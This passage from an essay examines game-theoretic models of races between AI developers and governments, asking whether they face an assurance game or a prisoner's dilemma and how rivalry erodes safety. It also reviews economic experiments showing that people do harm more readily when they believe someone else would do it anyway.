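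The most reluctant governments say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in reply. The governments most eager to arm, including the determined racers, also say "dove", but they are lying and arm anyway. Those in between say "hawk". They care most about matching the other side, and by saying "hawk" they learn exactly what it will do, because two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both arm.

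This removes the in-between governments from the group that says "dove", so they no longer pass the doubt on to the reluctant ones. A reluctant government that hears "dove" knows it may be hearing a lie, but if liars are rare enough, it will still risk not building. The probability of an arms race then falls from one to almost zero, even though no one enforces the promises.

The result shows only that talk can prevent a race. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and the model covers only two sides and a single decision. Talk is also useless if both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each knows that the other will do better by building, whatever either side has promised. We need to know which game AI developers are in before we can say whether they could talk their way out of a race.

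### Which game are AI developers playing?

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that companies may be racing in a situation that does not reward racing. She compares this to chess champions aggressively playing chess in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but not in a chess tournament, so any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake.

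A rival that races by mistake is still racing, though, so its behaviour remains good evidence about p. In an assurance game, the developer should respond to a high p by building, even if the rival has misunderstood its own interests. Grace's point is strongest if the payoffs are those of the shared disaster, as in the scene that gives her essay its title. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' haste gives no city a reason to bring in a horse of its own.

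Grace made a related argument in Time in 2023. In a classic arms race one side can get ahead and win, but in AI the winner may be "advanced AI itself". She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob. Sprinting makes sense only if Bob was likely to run anyway and one more runner adds little strain to the ice. Grace says that which game developers are in depends partly on how much the danger rises when another party speeds up and how the others respond.

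Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable global totalitarian regime, and thinks controlling superhuman systems is a hard but probably solvable problem.

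In the model, his fear of a Chinese victory lowers L. If L is −10 instead of 0 in the assurance game, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.13, so even a small chance that the rival will build can justify building. If L is −10 in the shared disaster, holding back is no longer always better. Losing is then worse than the terrible outcome of both building, and the developer should build once p exceeds 0.2. His confidence that the control problem can be solved also matters, because it keeps W and R from falling along with L.

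But lowering L cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because L does not affect whether building alone is better than mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against people who say that a race is unavoidable. It quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button".

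In the post's model, nothing changes if nobody builds. If anyone builds, there is some probability of doom, and otherwise the builder wins and the other side loses. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first. Building alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the probability of doom is below W/(W + D), where W now means the value of winning safely and D means how bad doom would be. This threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, both sides are in an assurance game, and the post concludes that their incentives allow an agreement not to build.

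This is a good reply to the claim that no agreement could ever hold, but it is less reassuring when there is no agreement. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. The post's assumptions then imply that a developer should build if it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 29 per cent. In practice, a developer with such a low threshold may behave much like one in a prisoner's dilemma until it has strong assurances that its rival won't build.

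The post also assumes that a second builder does not raise the probability of doom, so in its model building alongside a rival is always better than losing to it. In a reply to a reader, its author accepts that this changes if the loser's system can also cause doom. At high levels of risk, holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, as in the shared disaster.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption motivating the race is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would overpower every other military, losing the race would be terrible, but so would much of what could happen to a country that was winning. Losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it, and progress fast enough to leave all rivals behind would allow little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rivals that saw the system coming would have reason to attack before it was finished,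 unless they could steal the research and keep up, which would prevent a decisive lead. Even if everything worked, the few people in control of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

Each of these dangers lowers W, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that this is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They assign payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for building together and 0 for losing. The threshold is then about 0.89, so building is the better choice only if a government is almost certain that its rival will build. But these payoffs are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Aschenbrenner could agree that a decisive advantage makes all of these dangers worse and still think that the United States would probably survive them, in which case W might remain above H.

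*Against racing to AGI* questions how bad losing the race would be. An AI far ahead of all others might give its owner control over rivals, but a lead of one step might not, and rivals can stay close by stealing a model or training their own systems on its answers. The paper then presents the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 if both sides hold back, 4 for building alone, 2 if both build and 0 for losing. After describing the risks of a race, it lowers the payoff if both build from 2 to 1.

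Building remains the better choice at every fixed p after this change, because 1 is still more than 0 and 4 is still more than 3. The paper accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but it calls such certainty implausible and argues that one can influence what the opponent does. Its argument therefore depends on that influence, although the lower payoff means that much less is needed. Suppose the rival is 80 per cent likely to build if the developer builds. Holding back is then better only if it cuts that likelihood to below 20 per cent with the original payoffs, or below 47 per cent with the revised ones.

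*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states would race to superintelligence and when they would pause, assuming that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Both will pause, whatever they expect of each other, if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures the states are in an assurance game, in which each does better to race if it expects the other to race, and to pause if it expects the other to pause. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure victory.

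They also find that unequal states may choose differently. A state that is well ahead may do best to pause even though it expects the other to race, because it is likely to win anyway and hurrying would only add to the danger. In such a race, the other state's refusal to stop is not enough to justify the leader's haste.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be getting closer, and cite growing concern about AI among experts, governments and the public since 2023. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics, because a survey can show that people worry about extinction without showing how a government would weigh that risk against defeat by a rival. The papers that argue against racing are also less independent than they look, because Leonard Dung co-wrote three of them: Roussel and colleagues' paper, *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk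 of an AI Race*. The last of these adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Some models assume that someone will build AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries is guaranteed to develop it. The countries choose only whether to accelerate at the expense of reducing risks. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When it does not, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is a reasonable way to study how fast countries will go if AGI is certain to arrive, but it cannot support the claim of certainty because it assumes it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, extends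 a model of the AGI race to include risks that build up over time, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

Anyone using these models also has to choose whose payoffs to count. Most of the models treat a country as a single player, but Grace observes that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care far more than the rest of us about which company wins. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think that building it quickly would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying. The author replies that most government officials do not think this way, but the heads of AI companies might. The United States and China could therefore be in an assurance game while the companies inside them are in a prisoner's dilemma. Those companies would then want to keep building even if they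 were sure that all their rivals would stop.

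## How models of AI races link rivals, information and safety

A developer that has decided to build AI still has to choose how much care to take, and being in a race gives it an incentive to take less. Researchers have modelled how this incentive grows with the number of rivals, how much each minds losing, and what each knows about the others.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate and extend it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each team has a capability, c, the speed at which it could develop the technology without precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so each point of safety reduces its speed by one point, and the team with the highest score wins.

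The winner's safety level is the chance that no disaster happens. If a disaster happens, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, and both know this. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The weaker team can win by setting its safety just below 0.2, which is worth almost 0.2 to it. Losing is worth only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it cuts its safety and overtakes the stronger team.

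To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.25. The weaker team could then overtake only by going below 0.05, which would make winning worth less than 0.05 to it. Losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The stronger team wins, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. If enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5.

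Adding teams raises the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The figures for known capabilities come from Armstrong and colleagues' formula. The other figures follow from the same payoffs if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With n teams and a maximum capability of μ, each team in that case chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again capped at 1.

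| Teams | Enmity 0.8, capabilities known | Enmity 0.8, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.4, capabilities known | Enmity 0.4, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 53% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 67% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster can be higher when teams know more about their position in the race. A small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if it knows nothing about capabilities, but can decide the result if both teams know the race is close. The two teams in the example would each have chosen a safety level of 0.5 if they had known neither team's capability, and the risk would have been 50 per cent instead of 75. Knowing the capabilities makes the race safer if one team leads by more than 0.4, but this happens in only a quarter of two-team races.

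False beliefs about a rival can also reduce safety. If the stronger team overestimated the weaker one's capability as 0.5, it would think its lead was only 0.1 and lower its safety to 0.125. The chance of disaster would then rise to 87.5 per cent.

The model cannot be used to test the inevitability belief, though, because it assumes the belief is true. In the model, some team always wins, and no team can stop the race by withdrawing.

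Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. A firm then minds losing less, because it values some of what the winner's donations pay for. If the two teams promise half of the prize, and each considers the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the risk in the example falls from 75 to 60 per cent. They find that firms have most to gain from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. They also warn that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

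### When knowing more about a rival helps

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study capability and safety, specifically how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. But a developer may know how capable its rival is without knowing whether the rival has stopped, or ever would. Information about a rival's restraint can have quite different effects from information about its capability.

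In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, neither goes beyond the point at which advancing alone stops being worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

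They then suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive, and that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever others do. The second assumption is very close to the inevitability belief, expressed as a probability. In their example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing until disaster is worth about 1.2, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth about 0.7. Suppose also that news of a stop takes, on average, twice as long to arrive as a disaster takes to happen.

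With these figures, if each firm is more than about 91 per cent sure that the other would never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between about 83 and 91 per cent, rational firms stop at once in one equilibrium and never stop in another. Below 83 per cent, rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as each grows less sure that the other would never stop. At 50 per cent, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

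Two firms that would both be glad to stop can race to disaster because each wrongly believes that the other is unstoppable. In this example, the firms race only if they are very sure of this, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With less to gain from stopping, they would race even when less sure.

Faster news of a stop encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In the example, when each firm is about 92 per cent sure that its rival would never stop, they can still stop together if the news takes more than about 2.3 times the average time to disaster to arrive, or less than about 0.56 times. Between those delays, they can't. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things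 worse, even if a large one would help.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and start again. They assume that safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. Both firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the leader lets its rival catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research.

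If the hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, and if it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. From an equal start, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better to race as well, because it gets 0.3448 from racing immediately and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. The leader's belief about its rival therefore determines its best choice here, although slowing down in the hope that the rival will pace would lower its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent if the rival raced.

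Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can develop a system internally long before anyone outside sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead until its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. In the example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, so a firm that secretly races for one unit of time gains a lead of half a unit of capability. That lead makes its later profits about 65 per cent higher than if its rival had responded at once. In the middle range, pacing can therefore fail once the delay in detection exceeds a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal systems could shorten that delay.

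In their model, greater danger favours pacing because a disaster would end the firms' own profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system that does more harm than good. This can happen if a catastrophe would hit both sides no matter who deployed first, because the danger then gives neither side a reason to prefer deploying second.

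*Racing to Ruin* describes another way danger can fail to deter firms. If the risk continues after everyone stops, stopping no longer makes the firms safe, and only the risk added by further progress discourages them from continuing. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology then prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. So the effect of alarming news on a race depends on whether developers think they can still escape the danger by stopping.

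### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine the effect of the number of firms. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they find that dividing a fixed pool of an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Each firm in their model decides only once, so its only belief about rivals is an expectation of what they will choose.

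Gan separates the haste caused by rivalry from the haste firms would show without rivals. His model follows three companies as they advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the danger but delays the reward.

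He asks how much the hazard would have to fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. In his baseline, the three companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month, which reflects only their impatience. A company acting alone would require 0.75 per cent, because it counts only a third of the harm its own speed adds, and the rest falls on its rivals. Competition for a prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8.3 per cent.

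The results below assume that racing companies would take 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The length in the third row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| What drives the companies | Computing power used for capability research | Length | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, ignored harm and rivalry | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Impatience and ignored harm | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
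| Impatience and rivalry | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Impatience alone, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing rivalry first cuts risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91 per cent of the 69-point reduction a common rule would achieve. If the companies already count all the harm they cause, removing rivalry provides only the remaining 39 per cent of that reduction. The order matters because the effects of rivalry and ignored harm multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, rivalry accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the average falls to 44 per cent.

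These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. In his model, the companies' impatience and disregard for harm could not fully explain that pace, so rivalry had to account for the rest. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his figures as illustrative. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes the companies choose the assumed pace. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is almost a halt. If the rule is allowed to delay the technology by no more than a year, the risk falls only to 47 per cent.

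Gan also finds that each company hurries more when there are more companies. The risk rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 81 per cent with four. Gan gives each new company its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the companies. His figures assume that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new company brings its own danger, the risk still rises in the cases he calculates, but the companies don't necessarily hurry more.

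Extra safety work has a limited effect if companies can still choose their pace. When every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Gan concludes for similar reasons that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the race.

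Open publication slows development much more in Gan's model. If all the companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are without getting access to their work, which makes a close race more intense. In practice, publication would help less than in Gan's model, because companies publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who would also benefit.

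In Gan's model, one company can also lower the risk by acting alone. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. Even if the rivals had not responded, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the model treats each company's system as a separate source of danger.

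*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models danger as coming only from the most advanced system. If two firms are level and one stops while the other races on, the danger is the same as if both had raced. The replacement argument would then be right that stopping doesn't reduce the risk, unless the first firm's restraint influenced the second. Whether one company's withdrawal makes the world safer therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether the danger comes from the leading system or from every advanced system.

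In Gan's model, each company takes its rivals' choices as given and is certain that they will build. The model therefore shows how a company responds to its rivals' speed, but it doesn't separate the effect of believing the technology is inevitable from the effect of competing for the prize.

### What makes cooperation easier

In 2019, before most of these models existed, Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety:

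- the companies trust one another
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates

Although the early list was written in words, it fits the simple game of building or holding back. Trust lowers a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will build. Each of the other four conditions changes a payoff so that this chance must be higher before building becomes the better choice. The later models add that a condition can be hard to secure on its own. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, two firms with much to gain from stopping together still race if they trust each other too little.

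Askell and colleagues also proposed four strategies. Companies could work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their development to oversight, and strengthen the incentives to meet ethical and safety standards. They and others could also correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. A false belief that a rival will never slow down would be an obvious target, and *Racing to Ruin* implies that correcting it could sometimes end a race.

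No one knows how much a real company would slow down if its beliefs about its rivals changed. Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all work from assumed numbers, and none of them estimates this effect from data.

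## Experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

Economists have run experiments on how students and shoppers, though not AI developers, behave when they believe that someone else will cause a harm if they don't. These experiments give good evidence that the belief changes what people do, but much weaker evidence that it does so by changing how responsible they feel.

### Eight people and eight mice

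Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, 10 euros each to let a healthy young mouse be gassed. If a participant refused, the mouse would live for about two more years. Everyone watched a video of mice being gassed before deciding. The mice were left over from research, and laboratories normally kill such animals, so the experiment saved many of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.

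In one condition, 124 people decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Any member who agreed to the killing got 10 euros, whatever the others chose, but one agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. The members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices.

Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent agreed, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25). Every group had at least one member who agreed, so all the groups' mice died.

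No member's pay depended on what the others did, so nobody could gain by acting first. In AI companies, competition is hard to separate from the belief in inevitability, but here it can't explain the result. Resentment might explain some of it. Falk and colleagues note that people who care about fairness may take the money to avoid ending up with less than selfish members of their group.

Right after choosing, each group member estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, which would make their own choice pivotal. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to have agreed to the killing. The rank correlation was −0.54, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the two always move in opposite directions.

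### How the excuse spreads through a group

Falk and colleagues explain these choices with a simple rule. Let the value of 10 euros be 1, let c be how morally bad a person considers the eight deaths on the same scale, and let q be the person's estimate of the chance of being pivotal. Refusing gives up 1 for certain and prevents the deaths with probability q, so its expected benefit is qc. A person who weighs consequences therefore agrees if c is at most 1/q.

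For someone deciding alone, q is 1, so they agree only if the deaths bother them no more than 10 euros pleases them. Someone in a group who puts q at 25 per cent agrees even if the deaths bother them up to four times as much, that is, if c is 4 or less. If people value money in proportion to its amount, someone whose c is 4 would pay up to 40 euros to save the mice when deciding alone, but in this group they let the mice die for 10 euros.

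People could follow this rule without caring less about the mice or feeling less responsible for them, because only the chance that refusing will help goes down. A group member could feel entirely to blame for the deaths and still think that 10 euros is too much to pay for a small chance of preventing them. The experiment didn't measure how responsible people felt, so its results don't show whether the excuse eased anyone's conscience.

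The comparison between 46.0 and 58.6 per cent probably understates the effect of the group, because a pivotal group member could save eight mice, while a person alone could save only one. From people's choices and estimates, Falk and colleagues calculate that only 8.9 per cent would have accepted 10 euros for all eight deaths if deciding alone, and that the average moral cost of those deaths was about 71 euros. These figures are less certain than the raw results, because they depend on assuming that moral costs follow a particular statistical distribution and are unrelated to people's beliefs about others.

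The same estimates show how the excuse can spread. If about 9 per cent of people would agree even when they knew they were pivotal, the chance that seven others all refuse is 52 per cent. Everyone with a moral cost of up to 1.9 then agrees, which raises the share of people who agree to 22 per cent. The chance that all seven refuse then falls to 17 per cent, so everyone with a cost of up to 5.7 agrees and the share rises to 55 per cent. Repeating the calculation once more raises the share to 86 per cent.

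This resembles how doubt spreads between governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race. But governments there arm because it seems dangerous not to, while people here give in because refusing seems useless.

The spread stops at 86 per cent because an estimated 13.6 per cent of people refuse whatever they believe about the others. Falk and colleagues call them deontologists, people who follow a moral rule without weighing the consequences. The estimate fits the raw data fairly well. Of those who saw no chance of being pivotal, 17.9 per cent refused anyway, although some may have done so by mistake.

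In the experiment itself, agreement stayed well below 86 per cent because people greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. With more accurate beliefs, more of them would have taken the money. Even with this lower rate of agreement, few of them would have chosen the result alone. If we value the deaths as the participants did, group members lost the equivalent of about 65 euros each on average, after counting the money they received.

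The size of the group also matters. Falk and colleagues calculated, but did not test, what would happen if three people decided about the eight mice, and found several equilibria. If people start by expecting agreement only from those who would agree alone, agreement stops spreading at 14.0 per cent, because two other people are much more likely than seven to all refuse. But if everyone expects the worst, the share who agree can settle at 85.5 per cent. Expectations in a small group can therefore determine whether most people refuse or most agree. The small group is probably the better comparison for AI, which has few leading companies.

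### What people do once the harm is certain

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a different harm. Participants could take 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity got 120 euros if all members refused the money, and nothing if anyone took it. In some groups, everyone chose at once, as before. In others, members took turns, and each knew how many had already taken the money.

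Group members then played a surprise second round. Before it began, they learned whether anyone in their group had destroyed the donation in the first round. The table shows the share who took the money.

| How people decided | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | about 40% |
| In groups, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, taking turns | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in a group taking turns | 43.3% | 76.7% |

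The gap between people choosing alone and people choosing at the same time in groups was larger than in the mouse experiment, and less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). None of the groups whose members chose at the same time saved its donation in either round. Of the 30 groups whose members took turns, two saved theirs in each round.

People who decided alone behaved almost the same in the second round, but group members became more selfish after learning how the first round had ended. In the groups whose members chose simultaneously, those who came to think their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome were also more likely to take the money in the second round.

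The groups that took turns show what people do when the excuse is certainly true. In the first round, about 32 per cent of members took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with 95 per cent after someone had destroyed it.

Those who went first in the first round behaved much like people deciding alone. On average, they put the chance that all seven others would refuse at 31 per cent. Seventeen of the thirty refused the money, but only two of those seventeen were in groups that saved the donation. In the second round, most first movers took the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that some had hoped to set an example, or had not wanted to be the one who visibly destroyed the donation. After the first round, they had less reason to hope that others would follow, and a good excuse that someone else would take the money anyway.

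Participants could have taken the money and then understated their chance of being pivotal as an excuse. To check this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 observers with no part in the decision to estimate the same chance, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average estimate did not differ significantly from the average among participants in groups that chose simultaneously. If the participants had been making excuses, we would expect their average to be lower than the observers', but it was, if anything, slightly higher.

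This counts against the view that people adopt the belief only to justify what they have already done, but doesn't rule it out. Those who took the money may have lowered their estimates while those who refused raised theirs, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers have to change the belief themselves to find out whether it affects behavior.

### Doing what one considers wrong

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) tested this excuse in three laboratory markets. Participants earned money by trading, but each trade cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In the first market, each person could trade one unit. In the second, each could trade three, and the whole market was three times as large. A trader who refused in either of these markets could reduce the total amount of trade. In the third, any one person could trade everything on offer,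 so anyone who refused left the trade to somebody else.

In the market where any trader could be replaced, 83 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned almost nothing and did relatively great harm, compared with 16 per cent in the single-unit market and 32 per cent in the three-unit market. The amount of trade in the market with replaceable traders was not statistically different from what we would expect if nobody cared about the vaccines.

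Eighty-three per cent of participants attempted the worst trades, so the willingness to make them was not confined to a few unscrupulous people. The total alone could not show this, because nothing limited how much each person could trade and a few people could have produced all of it. When Ziegler and colleagues ran this market with only people whose moral preferences were close to the median, those participants traded just as much.

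In further sessions, the researchers asked traders whether they thought they were pivotal. Traders thought others were more likely to replace them in the market where one person could trade everything than in the three-unit market. Those who felt more replaceable traded more.

The researchers then changed these beliefs by choosing which information from earlier sessions to show to participants. Participants who were led to expect more of the other traders to be active traded more themselves. They can't have invented the belief to justify their trading, because the researchers gave it to them. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the belief affects conduct.

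Competition could explain some of the manipulation's effect, a weakness the experiment with the mice does not share. A trader who hesitates can lose a profitable deal to somebody else, so expecting busy rivals may make people trade sooner even if they feel no need for an excuse.

Replaceable traders broke a norm that they still recognised, much as Hinton called his own reason an excuse while giving it. Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how socially appropriate it was for someone deciding alone to take 1 euro instead of giving 1.50 euros to UNICEF, and 841 out of 1,022 called it inappropriate. Participants judged trading in a market a little less harshly, but considered it about equally inappropriate in all the markets.

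### Why a norm sometimes holds

Bartling and Özdemir are more hopeful about norms. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), they concluded from a series of experiments that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm can limit the effect of the replacement excuse. In an earlier version (2017), they reported that participants did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could otherwise do so. The published paper's more cautious wording is a reason not to treat the limit as firmly established.

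Both results could be right, because the strength of the excuse depends partly on how many people could step in. Suppose each possible replacement would do the harm half of the time. With one replacement, refusing has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the harm, and under the rule that Falk and colleagues propose, people agree only if the act feels at most twice as bad as the money feels good. With seven replacements, the chance is below 1 per cent, and people agree even if the act feels up to 128 times as bad. A norm that makes the act feel five times as bad as the money feels good would therefore stop someone in the first case but not in the second. Bartling and Özdemir studied what people do when another participant can act in their place, whereas the traders in the market studied by Ziegler and colleagues had several possible replacements.

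Norms also differ in strength. In a related study, *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) asked 62 people how most others would judge someone who took 20 Swiss francs and thereby cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. Sixty-one of them (98 per cent) expected disapproval, compared with 82 per cent for the UNICEF donation, so the two norms may not have been equally clear. However, the two groups answered different questions, and the related study did not test the replacement excuse.

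People can also call an act wrong for different reasons. Someone who objects to taking the money may consider it irrelevant that somebody else would take it, while someone who objects to children going without vaccines can tell themselves that the vaccines would be lost anyway. A rating of how inappropriate an act is doesn't show which objection a participant has.

Repetition may also weaken norms. In an earlier mouse experiment in 2013, 45.9 per cent of people deciding alone accepted a mouse's death for 10 euros, compared with 75.9 per cent of those trading in a market. However, the people deciding alone made only one decision, while the traders made decisions repeatedly. Bartling and colleagues varied repetition and trading separately in a study with 666 participants, and concluded that repetition had caused the decline in moral restraint.

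This criticism doesn't apply to the later comparison of individuals with groups of eight, because everyone in the mouse experiment decided once. Repetition alone also can't explain the differences Ziegler and colleagues found, since people decided equally often in every condition. But traders who break a norm repeatedly may gradually find it easier, and being replaceable could speed this up.

The number of possible replacements seems the simplest explanation, but nobody has shown that it is right. To test it, researchers would have to keep the norm the same and vary only how many others could step in.

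### When the excuse is only a form of words

In most of these experiments, other people really could do the harm instead. But Danzer and Holzmann (2025) changed only what participants read, as they report in the preliminary draft *Excuse My Behavior*. They analysed the answers of 2,369 people from a survey designed to be representative of Germany. Each participant chose between a cheaper option and one with lower carbon emissions for T-shirts, apples, and a journey from Munich to Paris, where the flight cost 85 euros and the train 110.

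The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the participants and put one of their choices into effect. Nobody travelled, but someone who had chosen the flight received the 25 euros it saved. For someone who had chosen the train, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kilograms, the difference between the two journeys.

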